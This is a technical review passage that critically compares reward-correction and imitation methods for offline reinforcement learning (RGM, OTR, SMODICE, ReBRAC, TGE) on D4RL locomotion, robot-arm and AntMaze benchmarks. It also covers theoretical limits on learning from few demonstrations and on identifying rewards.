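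In the simplest case, the recorded outputs scatter around their mean with variance σ², and the reward for producing ŷ is −u(ŷ − y)². Solving the inner problem then gives the model's outputs a variance of λ/(2u). The likelihood is highest when this variance equals σ², so the best u is λ/(2σ²), which penalizes errors less when the data are noisier. Training with this reward produces the same model as fitting it directly by maximum likelihood.

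Benechehab and colleagues tested the approach on tables of data and on world models for the halfcheetah, leaving language models to future work. A rule of thumb based on the formula for u raised accuracy from 79.8 to 82.0 per cent in predicting credit defaults, and from 48.6 to 52.4 per cent in classifying poker hands. For the world models, they learned u by implicit differentiation. On the expert data, this reduced the squared error of the predictions from 5.39 with ordinary likelihood training to 1.76. But the negative log-likelihood, which the outer problem is supposed to minimise, rose from 0.49 to 2.08. They did not train policies in these world models, so it is unknown whether the smaller squared error would help a method such as Offline ML-IRL.

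## Results on simulated robots, compared with simpler methods

Bi-level methods train several networks at once and need careful tuning, so they are worth using only if they beat simpler ways of using the same data and demonstrations. The main evidence for RGM comes from the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets. Li and colleagues gave RGM one expert trajectory for each robot and trained it on the same true, half-flipped and fully flipped reward labels as the standard algorithms. Each score averages the last ten evaluations of five training runs.

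### Right labels and wrong ones

The mean scores in the paper are 54.1, 52.0 and 41.9. The last figure does not match the average of the scores for the separate datasets, which is 44.4. The table below shows averages of those separate scores, and each of its first four rows covers the three robots.

| Dataset | RGM, true labels | RGM, half flipped | RGM, all flipped | CQL, true labels | Cloning |
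|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 11.3 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| medium | 56.6 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 58.3 | 56.9 |
| medium-replay | 48.1 | 48.5 | 40.1 | 72.6 | 26.9 |
| medium-expert | 100.0 | 92.5 | 84.4 | 101.9 | 71.7 |
| All twelve | 54.0 | 51.7 | 44.4 | 61.3 | 39.5 |

RGM averages 16 points more than the best of three standard offline algorithms (TD3+BC, IQL and CQL) when half the reward signs are flipped, and 30 points more when all of them are. But RGM also had an expert trajectory, which those algorithms cannot use.

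When the labels are right, RGM scores 4 to 7 points below the same three algorithms. Most of the gap comes from the medium-replay data, where good labels matter most and RGM averages 48, while the three algorithms average between 62 and 73. On the halfcheetah's random data, RGM scores 0.2 with every kind of label, the same as cloning, while CQL with true labels scores 20.0.

With every label reversed, RGM leads cloning by only 5 points, or 2.4 by the printed mean. It leads by about 13 points on each of the medium-replay and medium-expert datasets but trails by 12.5 on the medium data. Nearly all of that deficit comes from the walker, where RGM scored 38.4 and cloning 75.3. Someone who suspected that the labels were badly wrong would therefore have done better on that dataset with cloning, which uses neither the labels nor the expert demonstrations.

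### How much the labels contribute

Li and colleagues did not train RGM with all rewards set to zero, but the half-flipped run comes close to that control because its labels are noise that averages to zero. Over the twelve datasets, RGM scored 27.5 points more in total with true labels than with half-flipped ones. The hopper's medium-expert data account for 19 of those points and its random data for the other 8.5. On the remaining ten datasets, the gains and losses cancel out.

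Most of the performance therefore came from the expert trajectory and the recorded behaviour, and correct labels added little. This is to be expected, since the method's exact solution subtracts the labels. Even the 19 points may be partly due to chance, because the half-flipped score on that dataset has a standard deviation of 10.7.

RGM did not fully correct the reward labels even when they were wrong in the same way at every step. Flipping all the labels instead of half lowered its score from 72.3 to 38.4 on walker medium and from 87.1 to 66.0 on hopper medium-expert.

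In a separate test, Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the true rewards. RGM averaged 49.4 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1 and 45.0 when it had a standard deviation of 10. The 49.4 is lower than RGM's score with half the reward signs flipped, although mildly noisy labels contain much more information than half-flipped ones. Most of the difference comes from two random datasets. RGM scored 8.5 on hopper random with mild noise and 21.2 with half the signs flipped, and on walker random it scored 0.6 and 7.7. With five seeds, such differences may have little to do with the labels. Li and colleagues ran no other algorithm on the noisy labels, so the test can't show that RGM tolerates noise better than its competitors.

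Training a different learner on the corrected rewards is a better test of the correction itself. Li and colleagues flipped half the reward labels, corrected them with RGM, and trained standard offline algorithms on the result. The algorithms recovered most of the performance lost to the flipped labels, and on some datasets they learned better policies than with the true rewards, even though RGM had fitted the corrected rewards to its own penalty. Li and colleagues again did not include a run with zero rewards for comparison.

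### Sparse rewards

RGM scored highest on all four sparse-reward datasets that Li and colleagues tried. Lift and Can come from Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm problems. In Lift the arm picks up a cube, and in Can it moves a can to a set place. The scores are success rates in per cent.

| Task | RGM | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 90.3 | 87.3 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 65.3 |
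| Can | 66.7 | 55.3 | 64.7 | 50.0 | 64.7 |
| AntMaze medium-play | 13.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AntMaze medium-diverse | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leads on Lift and Can are 3 and 2 points, and expert data for these tasks were fairly plentiful. A single experienced operator supplied 9,666 transitions for Lift and 23,207 for Can, about 4 per cent of the size of the main datasets. In the locomotion tests, the expert trajectory was about 0.1 per cent of the size of a million-step dataset. With so many human demonstrations for Lift and Can, the obvious comparison is a policy cloned from them alone, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

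The AntMaze result is less impressive than it looks. RGM received 30 successful trajectories from an IQL agent trained on dense rewards, while the baselines received the sparse rewards without the usual subtraction of 1. IQL does well with the subtraction. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that it succeeds 71.2 per cent of the time on medium-play and 70.0 per cent on medium-diverse, using an older release of the datasets. On version 2, which Li and colleagues used, *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) reports 75.5 and 72.9 per cent.

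Li and colleagues mention the subtraction in a footnote and cite earlier work showing that shifting every reward is equivalent to starting the value estimates at a different level. The subtraction therefore amounts to a change to the learner, and it needs no demonstrations or map of the maze. RGM's scores of 13.7 and 3.3 show that it can learn something from 30 demonstrations, but the subtraction is far simpler and gives several times the success rate.

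### Borrowed data

RGM's gains are clearest when data is shared between tasks. Each test combined 1,000 episodes of mediocre behaviour on a target task with 2,000 episodes from a robot learning a different task. CDS relabelled the other task's episodes with the target task's rewards and used learned values to pick the relevant ones. CDS+UDS set their rewards to zero. RGM kept their original rewards and received one expert trajectory for the target task. The maximum return is 1,000.

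| Target task and borrowed data | CDS | CDS+UDS | RGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot: stand, with walking | 486 | 415 | 753 |
| Two-legged robot: stand, with running | 456 | 440 | 620 |
| Two-legged robot: stand, with flipping | 492 | 371 | 746 |
| Four-legged robot: walk, with running | 528 | 156 | 900 |
| Four-legged robot: walk, with fast rolling | 476 | 439 | 493 |
| Four-legged robot: walk, with jumping | 534 | 522 | 491 |
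| Mean | 495.3 | 390.5 | 667.0 |

RGM does much better in four of the six comparisons. It does better with fast rolling and worse with jumping, but both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

RGM outperformed CDS even though CDS had the right reward for every transition. The only thing RGM had that CDS lacked was an expert trajectory of the target task, which may explain the entire lead. An imitation method with the same trajectory and no rewards would have settled the question, but the test didn't include one. Adding such a trajectory to the data for CDS would also have been informative.

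### Imitation from mixed data

DWBC and SMODICE are the closest competitors that Li and colleagues tested on D4RL. Both learn from a few demonstrations and a large mixed dataset without reward labels. DWBC is behaviour cloning weighted by a discriminator. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025), which still uses DWBC as a baseline, explains that the discriminator is trained with positive-unlabelled learning. This method treats the demonstrations as good examples and the rest of the data as an unknown mixture, so that good transitions in the dataset don't all count as bad.

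In RGM's main comparison, SMODICE averaged 33.2 and DWBC averaged 24.6 (the paper prints 22.6), both below plain cloning at 39.5. Li and colleagues attribute this to the methods' assumption that the dataset already contains many expert trajectories. However, DWBC did very well on one dataset, the walker's random data, where it scored 68.3 while RGM scored 3.9 with true labels.

SMODICE's average is low largely because of two walker results, 1.0 on medium and 29.8 on medium-expert. The published scores that Dong and colleagues collected for SMODICE with one demonstration are 67.8 and 94.8. Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, got 71.3 from medium walker data and one expert episode. SMODICE's failure on the walker was evidently due to something specific to RGM's runs.

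The same problem affects a second comparison. Li and colleagues tried to meet the imitation methods' assumption by adding 200 expert trajectories to each hopper and halfcheetah dataset and 100 to each walker dataset. RGM then averaged 78.3, SMODICE 61.3, DWBC 39.7 and cloning 37.8. SMODICE won on all four halfcheetah datasets, by 5 to 32 points, but scored 6.5, 8.9 and 14.1 on three of the four walker datasets. Without those three, SMODICE would average 78.5 and RGM 76.0.

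Qu and colleagues report 70.0 for SMODICE on medium walker data with 200 hidden expert trajectories, so a score of 6.5 on a similar mixture seems unlikely to be typical. RGM's advantage over imitation methods therefore depends on a few results that other groups did not get, although leaving out a method's failures does make it look better.

### New labels from one demonstration

A simpler strategy is to discard the reward labels, compute new ones from the demonstrations, and run an ordinary offline algorithm on the relabelled data. This strategy has no inner and outer problem because the new labels stay fixed once computed. Three versions of it are relevant here.

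ORIL trains a discriminator to separate the demonstrations from the rest of the data and uses its output as the reward. UDS, in the form Luo and colleagues tested, keeps the true rewards of the demonstration and gives all other data the lowest reward in the environment. This is nearly the same as a control where every reward is constant, since only one trajectory has different rewards.

The third version is optimal-transport reward labelling (OTR), which Luo and colleagues introduced. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match two sets of points. OTR labels one recorded episode at a time, in these steps:

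1. Calculate a cost for every pair of a recorded state and an expert state, based on the angle between the two lists of numbers that describe them.
2. Give every state in the episode an equal share of weight, and do the same for the demonstration.
3. Find the plan that moves all the weight from one to the other at the lowest total cost.
4. Give each recorded state a reward of minus its part of that cost.

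Luo and colleagues then pass the rewards through an exponential function, rescale them and train IQL. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the transport plan as a soft map of which parts of a trajectory resemble which parts of the demonstration.

Suppose an episode has two states, x₁ and x₂, and the demonstration has two, y₁ and y₂. The cost of matching x₁ is 0.1 with y₁ and 0.3 with y₂. The cost of matching x₂ is 0.2 with y₁ and 0.8 with y₂. Matching the states in order gives an average cost of (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45, and swapping them gives (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25. The swap is the best plan, so x₁ gets a reward of −0.3/2 = −0.15 and x₂ gets −0.2/2 = −0.10.

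A cruder rule would reward each state by its negative distance to the nearest expert state, which gives −0.1 to x₁ and −0.2 to x₂. The two rules rank the states in opposite orders. The cruder rule matches both states to y₁, whereas transport must match every state in the demonstration, so an episode cannot get high rewards by staying near one expert state.

Neither Luo and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues tested RGM, and the RGM paper includes neither ORIL nor optimal transport, so these methods' scores can only be compared across papers. The table shows averages over nine D4RL datasets, excluding the random ones. The SMODICE score is from the collection by Dong and colleagues, and the cloning, DemoDICE, UDS, ORIL, OTR and IQL scores are from Luo and colleagues.

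| Method | Rewards it learns from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | none | 51.9 |
| UDS with IQL | lowest reward for all but one trajectory | 55.0 |
| RGM | labels with all signs flipped | 56.3 |
| SMODICE | discriminator | 60.2 |
| DemoDICE | discriminator | 65.0 |
| ORIL with IQL | discriminator | 65.4 |
| RGM | labels with half the signs flipped | 65.7 |
| RGM | true labels | 68.2 |
| OTR with IQL | optimal transport | 76.2 |
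| IQL | true labels | 76.9 |

With useless labels, RGM scores about the same as DemoDICE and ORIL, which also learn from a discriminator but ignore the labels. OTR uses no labels but scores 8 points higher than RGM does with perfect labels. Its lead is largest on the medium-replay data, where it averages 64.0 and RGM with half-flipped labels averages 48.5.

Luo and colleagues used different demonstrations from RGM's, which complicates the comparison. They chose the episode with the highest true return in each dataset. On the medium datasets, that episode is weaker than RGM's expert trajectory but more similar to the rest of the data. Results for the same method also vary so much between groups that gaps of a few points in the table mean little. For example, ORIL scores 110.6 on walker medium-expert in the runs by Luo and colleagues and 11.6 in the collection by Dong and colleagues.

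OTR is also fast. Labelling a million transitions takes about a minute on a graphics card, and training IQL takes another 20 minutes. Li and colleagues give RGM's training time as an hour and a half in one place and two and a half hours in another, on different software but a similar card.

### Simpler labels and a stronger learner

Dong and colleagues tested how much of OTR is necessary. They compared it with the crude nearest-state rule, a version of optimal transport that accounts for the order of events, and a rule that matches each step only to the corresponding part of the demonstration. They trained several offline algorithms on all four kinds of label, using ten seeds for the main results. One of the algorithms was ReBRAC, a stronger relative of TD3+BC that also applies its penalty for unfamiliar actions to the value estimates.

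Policies trained with IQL on the four kinds of label averaged between 73.5 and 78.7 across the nine datasets, compared with 78.8 for true rewards. Labels that respected the order of events did slightly better. With a tuned ReBRAC, that difference disappeared, and all four kinds averaged between 83.6 and 84.3. The nearest-state rule, which can be written in one line, scored 84.2.

The choice of learner affected scores more than the choice of labels. Average scores with the nearest-state labels were 66.9 for TD3+BC, 75.5 for IQL and 84.2 for ReBRAC. RGM's own learner reaches only 68.2 on the same datasets with true rewards, so some of RGM's shortfall probably comes from the inner problem rather than the correction. This agrees with the complaints about DICE methods on continuous tasks, and is a reason to judge RGM's corrected rewards by how well another algorithm performs when trained on them.

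Dong and colleagues tuned ReBRAC separately for each dataset and each kind of label, keeping the settings that scored best. Computing those scores requires the true reward, so the tuned figures are optimistic. With default settings, the nearest-state rule still averaged 83.2, but the rule that matches corresponding parts dropped to 75.6, mainly because its score on halfcheetah medium fell to 2.4.

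Labels from one demonstration also did not fully replace the true reward. ReBRAC with true rewards averaged 88.5. About 70 per cent of its lead over the nearest-state rule came from the halfcheetah, whose episodes never end early. On the halfcheetah's medium data, the score was 65.6 with true rewards and between 44.5 and 50.8 with the four kinds of label.

### Methods that resist corrupted rewards

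Another approach leaves wrong labels in the data and makes the learner less sensitive to them, without using demonstrations. Robust IQL (RIQL), for example, replaces the squared error in IQL's value learning with a Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. It also trains several value networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates, so that one inflated estimate has less influence.

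If nine of ten similar transitions have a label of 1 and the tenth has a corrupted label of 100, the value that minimises squared error is their mean, 10.9. A Huber loss that switches from squared to linear at an error of 1 is minimised at 1.11.

This protects against rare, extreme errors. It can't help when half the signs are flipped at random, because five labels of 1 and five of −1 give a value of 0 under either loss. Nor can it help when every sign is flipped, because there are then no outliers. Robust learners and demonstration-based methods therefore suit different kinds of error. A natural comparison would use labels that are mostly right, with a minority of large errors, but RGM's experiments don't include such a case. Li and colleagues did not compare RGM with any algorithm designed for corrupted rewards, and RIQL appeared only after their paper.

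### Results with one expert episode in 2026

Qu and colleagues tested recent imitation methods with one expert episode that records states but not actions. Their own method, TGE, is another way of labelling data by distance. It first trains a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from recorded stretches of behaviour. The model's internal description of a stretch then serves as its position, and the reward is higher the closer that position is to those of the expert's stretches:

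r = average of −log(1 + distance/σ) over the nearest expert stretches,

where σ sets the scale. The logarithm falls slowly, so even data far from the expert get rewards that differ from one another. A density ratio, such as the one in RGM's outer problem, is close to zero for all such data and gives the learner little to go on.

The competing methods all try to match the states the expert visits. PW-DICE measures the mismatch using optimal transport, DILO uses a form of the chi-squared divergence, and IOSTOM matches pairs of successive states without first training a discriminator. The table shows averages over four robots (hopper, halfcheetah, walker and a four-legged ant). The main data were a million transitions from random or mediocre policies, with 200, 30 or no expert trajectories hidden among them. Each score comes from five seeds.

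| Main data | Hidden expert trajectories | SMODICE | PW-DICE | DILO | IOSTOM | TGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 200 | 103.4 | 107.0 | 106.5 | 109.0 | 110.0 |
| random | 30 | 28.4 | 81.6 | 90.2 | 99.9 | 103.2 |
| medium | 200 | 72.4 | 83.2 | 98.4 | 108.8 | 112.4 |
| medium | 30 | 64.1 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 105.6 |
| medium | 0 | 64.7 | 69.9 | 62.7 | 67.4 | 81.1 |
| medium and random | 0 | 60.0 | 45.9 | 51.5 | 47.1 | 73.7 |

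TGE performs best in every row. IOSTOM is close behind when the data contain some expert behaviour, but otherwise its results are similar to those of the older methods. RGM was not in this comparison either, but the fifth row resembles RGM's own test on medium data.

Qu and colleagues also ran ReBRAC with the same reward for every transition, a control missing from the RGM paper. On the medium data without hidden experts, this control averaged 59.7 over the hopper, halfcheetah and walker, and TGE averaged 66.8. RGM averaged 56.6 on D4RL's medium datasets for these robots, with true labels and an expert trajectory that included actions. If the data are comparable, a strong learner with no reward information did slightly better than RGM. On random data with 30 hidden expert trajectories, the uniform reward averaged 35.9 over all four robots and TGE averaged 98.9, so the demonstration supplied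 most of the useful signal there.

That 98.9 comes from the table with the uniform-reward control. The corresponding figure in the main results is 103.2 for what appears to be the same setting, mostly because the hopper's score is 106.2 there and 88.9 in the control table. One uniform-reward entry for the halfcheetah is also identical to another cell, including the standard deviation, and is probably a copying error. Neither problem changes which methods lead on these robots.

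On tasks with a simulated robot hand, the methods rank differently. When the dataset combined data from a cloned policy with 30 expert trajectories, TGE scored 11.2 at opening a door, while IOSTOM scored 89.1 and DILO 100.9. Qu and colleagues suggest that the distances they measure reflect the phase of a task more than success at it. A failed grasp of the handle may look more like an expert's grasp than a successful push of the door does.

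## What a small expert set cannot fix

### Actions missing from the data

RGM trains its policy by weighted cloning, so the policy learns only from recorded actions. Correcting the reward can change the weights of those actions, but it can't add actions missing from the data. The random halfcheetah dataset contains no competent running apart from the one expert trajectory that RGM adds, and RGM scored 0.2 there with every kind of label.

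Li and colleagues also trained RGM and two imitation methods with 10, 40 and 80 expert trajectories. They do not state which reward labels RGM used in these runs. The table shows each method's average score over the hopper, halfcheetah and walker.

| Dataset | RGM, 10 | RGM, 40 | RGM, 80 | SMODICE, 10 | SMODICE, 40 | SMODICE, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 12.4 | 18.5 | 65.6 | 1.2 | 58.3 | 79.9 |
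| medium | 56.3 | 57.4 | 58.5 | 32.7 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| medium-replay | 44.5 | 53.9 | 61.7 | 34.9 | 45.8 | 46.3 |
| medium-expert | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.5 | 61.9 | 59.4 | 71.6 |
| All twelve | 51.4 | 56.3 | 70.6 | 32.7 | 49.4 | 58.4 |

The paper reports 56.5 for RGM with 40 trajectories and 44.9 for SMODICE, though two digits in the SMODICE figure appear to be swapped. The other imitation method, DWBC, barely changed, with means of 35.6, 38.5 and 37.5.

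RGM did not measurably improve when it was given ten demonstrations instead of one, since its one-trajectory means were already 54.1 with true labels and 52.0 with half the signs flipped. About 70 per cent of the improvement between 10 and 80 trajectories came from the random datasets. The walker's random data alone account for 45 per cent, because RGM's score there rose from −0.1 with 40 trajectories to 109.1 with 80.

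RGM's pseudocode merges the demonstrations into the main dataset, so the extra trajectories in these runs gave the discriminator more examples of expert behaviour and also gave the policy more good actions to copy. The large gains on random data suggest that having more good actions to copy matters a great deal.

But missing actions can't explain all of RGM's low scores, because it also scored poorly on datasets that contained good actions. On the walker's random data with 40 demonstrations, RGM scored −0.1 and SMODICE scored 92.9. The halfcheetah's medium-replay data hold about 202,000 transitions in version 2 of D4RL, which Li and colleagues used. With 80 expert trajectories added, about 28 per cent of the merged dataset is expert behaviour, but RGM still scored only 54.0.

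Merging one expert demonstration into the data adds only a single narrow path through the state space, and a robot that drifts off it returns to states where the data contain random actions. The merged data still formally meet the usual coverage condition, which requires data only where a good policy goes. For Offline ML-IRL, Zeng and colleagues need transitions only where the expert goes. Li, Misra and colleagues likewise assume that the data cover what the best policy does, and note that in the worst case no learner can match that policy without such coverage.

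### How many demonstrations imitation needs

If the labels are worthless, the demonstrations have to define the task, and there are limits on how much any algorithm can learn from a few of them. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, consider tasks with |S| states, episodes of H steps and N expert trajectories. The learner sees no rewards and cannot interact with the environment. They prove that for every learning algorithm there is some task on which its expected return falls short of the expert's by at least a constant times

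|S|H²/N.

When the expert always takes the same action in a given state, behaviour cloning achieves this rate, so no other method can improve on its worst-case performance by more than a constant factor.

In the formula, |S|/N is roughly the chance, at each step, of reaching a state that the demonstrations lack. This can happen at any of the H steps, and the learner may then lose the reward for up to H remaining steps, because it has no data on what the expert would do there or where its own actions lead. Letting the learner run N episodes and query the expert along the way does not improve the worst case.

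Knowing the transition probabilities does help. The lower bound then falls to |S|H/N, and for a deterministic expert Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm whose shortfall is at most about

min( H√(|S|/N), |S|H^1.5/N ).

In a problem with 100 states, 1,000 steps and a maximum reward of 1 per step, cloning needs about a million demonstrations to bring the worst-case shortfall below a tenth of the maximum return. With known transitions, 10,000 are enough. Both figures ignore constants.

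RGM falls between these two settings because its large dataset reveals the transitions in the places it covers. The bound for known transitions would still apply if the labels were noise and the dataset had nothing to do with the task. But the D4RL datasets, apart from the random ones, come from policies trained on the true reward, so the recorded behaviour itself contains information about the task.

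The bounds also describe the hardest tasks, and many tasks are much easier. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning from a single trajectory makes no errors in an example that earlier work meant to show cloning's errors compounding. In the tests of Offline ML-IRL, cloning with ten trajectories reached 92 per cent of the expert's return on the hopper task.

Later lower bounds on the number of demonstrations depend on whether the expert is deterministic or stochastic. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists two from Foster and colleagues (2024). Reducing the shortfall to ε requires at least on the order of H/ε demonstrations from a deterministic expert, or 1/ε² from a stochastic one. Halving ε therefore doubles the first bound and quadruples the second.

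Recording rare situations takes many demonstrations, even when the expert is perfectly consistent. If an expert meets some state in 1 per cent of episodes, it takes 299 trajectories to have a 95 per cent chance of recording that state at least once.

### What the discriminator learns from 1,000 steps

RGM uses a discriminator with more than 270,000 weights to estimate how expert-like each transition is. In the locomotion tests, the discriminator has 1,000 expert transitions to learn from, and a network of that size could memorise them. The published settings include a penalty on the gradients of the value network V but list none for the discriminator.

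If the discriminator memorised the demonstration perfectly, the ideal correction would reward only its 1,000 steps. RGM would then be an indirect way of cloning one trajectory, and the large dataset would contribute nothing.

Smaller errors in the estimated density ratio also matter. In the KL version, the ideal reward includes α times the logarithm of this ratio, so at α = 0.5, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten shifts the reward by 1.15. That is as large as a typical difference between labels, which are standardised to have a standard deviation of 1. Similar errors at successive steps add up.

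Li and colleagues did not test the discriminator on expert transitions it had not seen, so their results do not show how much it memorised. The correction separated expert data from other data in their measurements, but memorising the demonstrations would produce the same separation. The line-walking experiment is better evidence of generalisation, because the learned reward also favoured the right action between the expert's seven positions. However, that task has only two numbers, one for the state and one for the action, while the walker has 23.

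On the medium data, RGM gained only 2 points when the number of demonstrations rose from 10 to 80, so estimation can't be the main bottleneck there. The most likely cause is the penalty for leaving the data, which keeps the policy near the mediocre behaviour that makes up most of the dataset. Other methods do better on comparable data. With one demonstration and 30 expert trajectories mixed into medium data, the distance-based labels of Qu and colleagues led to an average score of 105.6.

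### Copying the expert's mistakes

A policy that matches the expert's visits earns exactly the expert's return. If the expert hesitates at every doorway, the policy with the smallest reward gap hesitates too.

The correction can make a good policy worse. In the two-action example with true labels and α = 0.2, the cautious policy takes the better action, B, 97.4 per cent of the time before correction. Minimising the reward gap changes each reward by only 0.14, but that lowers the figure to the expert's 90 per cent.

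Li and colleagues argue that RGM, unlike imitation methods, can use the task's rewards to improve on the behaviour in the data. The limit on the reward correction leaves some room for this. A convincing test would check whether RGM outperforms a mediocre demonstrator when the reward labels are correct, but they did not run one. RGM's above-expert score of about 108 on the walker's medium-expert data is weak evidence of such improvement, because plain cloning scores 107.5 on the same data.

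AntMaze comes closest to such a test. Li and colleagues describe its 30 demonstrations as possibly suboptimal, but all 30 reach the goal, and RGM rarely did.

Theory offers a more careful way to treat an imperfect expert. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, measure how well a candidate reward r fits the expert by

(best possible return under r) − (expert's return under r).

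For an optimal expert, this difference should be zero. If we know instead that the expert falls short of optimal by between L and U, a reward fits when the difference lies in that range. For example, with L = 0 and U = 20, a reward that gives the expert a return of 90 fits as long as no policy could earn more than 110.

This allowance makes the demonstrations less useful for narrowing down the task. With L = 0, every reward that fits a perfect expert still fits, but so do many others. RGM makes no such allowance, since its outer problem treats any departure from the expert as an error.

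### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even unlimited demonstrations from a perfect expert would not reveal the true reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows this with a count for learners with an entropy bonus. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers, but a policy supplies only n(k − 1) because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

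The same paper shows that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it has demonstrations by experts pursuing the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. Each additional set of demonstrations adds nk equations but only n unknowns. The D4RL experiments use a single expert in a single simulator, so they provide only one set.

The ambiguity is harmless for producing a good policy in the same environment, because potential-based shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, but it matters when the environment changes. Suppose a corrected reward contains a shaping bonus of 45 for turning right and a loss of 50 one step later, which cancels the bonus when γ = 0.9. If somebody rebuilds the maze so that turning right leads elsewhere, the robot still receives the bonus but never the loss, so it turns right for no good reason.

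Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. A proof in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a shaping reward built from a potential of X in one state and zero in all others. At the discount factor γ₁ for which it was built, this reward leads to the same behaviour as a reward of zero. Under another discount factor γ₂, summing the terms shows that each later visit to the state is worth (γ₁ − γ₂)X before discounting. With X = 100, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 means that a reward that favoured no behaviour now adds 9 for each such visit.

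A fixed dataset adds a further ambiguity. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that offline data cannot determine which rewards make the expert optimal unless they cover enough of the environment. Suppose an expert drives to a place with a reward of 5, and the data never show where a side road leads. A candidate reward that also gives 10 at a distant town fits the expert's behavior if the side road does not lead there, but not if it does. More recordings of the same routes would not show where the side road leads.

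One solution is to bound the set of rewards consistent with the expert's behavior using two other sets. The first contains the rewards that make the expert optimal no matter where the unseen actions lead, and the second contains those that make the expert optimal for at least one possibility. The first set is never empty because it always includes a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others, but maximizing that reward just means copying the expert.

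With expert data alone, the first set is hardly more useful than that example. Every reward function in it must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning then moves closer to behaviour cloning and inherits its limitations. If the data also show that another action leads to a different next state than the expert's action does, some reward functions in the first set can give that action more immediate reward and still make the expert optimal in the long run. This is a good argument for the large mixed datasets that RGM and Offline ML-IRL use, even when the reward labels are useless.

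### Giving the corrected reward to another learner

On some D4RL datasets, standard offline algorithms learned better policies from RGM's corrected rewards than from the true ones. The two-action example suggests an explanation that doesn't require RGM to have found the true reward or a better one.

There, RGM has to make B's reward exceed A's by 3.58 when α is 1, although the true difference is only 1. The excess compensates for the pull of the dataset. A learner with a different strength of caution gets a different policy from the same corrected reward:

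| Learner's α | Takes B under the true reward | Takes B under the corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 38% |
| 1 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 99.7% |

Only the learner with α = 1 matches the expert. A less cautious learner chooses the expert's usual action more often than the expert does, which raises its return here because that action is the better one. Such exaggeration in the rewards may explain why some algorithms did better with the corrected rewards than with the true ones. If the expert's usual action were a mistake, the same exaggeration would make the policy repeat it almost every time.

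Li and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the rewards to one value of α, so the rewards may not be the best ones for other algorithms. Their test also kept the robots and physics the same, as did Zeng and colleagues when they moved a learned reward from one dataset to another, so any shaping in the reward would still have cancelled. To test whether these methods recover the purpose of a task, researchers would have to change the environment, for example by making the robot's leg heavier, and then train on the old corrected reward.

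### Dangers the expert never meets

A careful expert avoids danger, so the demonstrations contain no examples of it. If the labels also omit the penalty for, say, a steep drop, neither source marks the drop as worse than any other place the expert did not visit.

RGM discourages the drop if it appears in the dataset, because the expert's density ratio there is zero. But the ratio is also zero on level ground that the expert had no reason to cross. Failing to distinguish the two does not matter as long as the robot stays on the expert's path. Lazzati and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that a reward can make the expert's policy optimal regardless of which actions the reward makes best in states the expert never reaches, since an optimal policy never reaches them either.

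A real robot would not follow the path so exactly. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of being knocked somewhere new at each step, there is a 63 per cent chance that this happens within 1,000 steps. It then has to choose between the drop and the level ground, and the corrected reward does not reliably favour the ground.

The best counterargument is the survival instinct, which is that a sufficiently pessimistic learner rarely leaves the data. Li, Misra and colleagues conclude from this that offline learning is safe whatever the labels, provided that the data contain only safe states. This guarantee is useful in practice for records from well-supervised machines. If a supervisor always stopped the robot before it reached a drop, the drop is missing from the data, and pessimism keeps the policy away from it.

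The guarantee weakens when the records include accidents. Hospitals, for example, continue to record patients whose condition gets worse, so the data include bad states and the decisions that followed them. Removing those records would restore the protection but would also remove the examples of recovery. A person can add penalties for known dangers to the labels, and the fire experiment suggests that RGM would keep such a penalty if the expert avoids the dangerous place. Li and colleagues trained RGM on labels with false penalties on safe squares, but never on labels that lacked a real penalty.

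### Choosing settings without a score

The strength of caution, α, has a large effect on the policy, and Li and colleagues used different values for different tasks.

| Task | α | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-replay data | 4 | KL |
| All other D4RL locomotion data, and AntMaze | 0.5 | KL |
| Lift and Can | 2 | chi-squared |
| Four-legged walking with data from jumping | 0.3 | KL |
| All other tests with borrowed data | 3 | KL |

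A single value of α worked for RGM on eleven of the twelve locomotion datasets. But on the four-legged robot, RGM needed α = 0.3 when the borrowed data came from jumping and 3 when they came from running, although the target task was the same. Li and colleagues do not explain how they chose these values. They give a rule for choosing the divergence without the true reward, but no comparable rule for α.

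Someone with doubtful labels and no simulator has no obvious score for choosing α, which sets the level of caution. Choosing the α with the smallest estimated reward gap favours too little caution. In the two-action example with wrong labels and corrections of at most 1, the best policy takes B 40 per cent of the time at α = 1, 65 per cent at α = 0.5 and 90 per cent at α = 0.28. The gap shrinks each time, so this rule would select the lowest of these values. In a large problem, low caution also means relying more on estimated values and density ratios, and the estimated gap depends on those same estimates.

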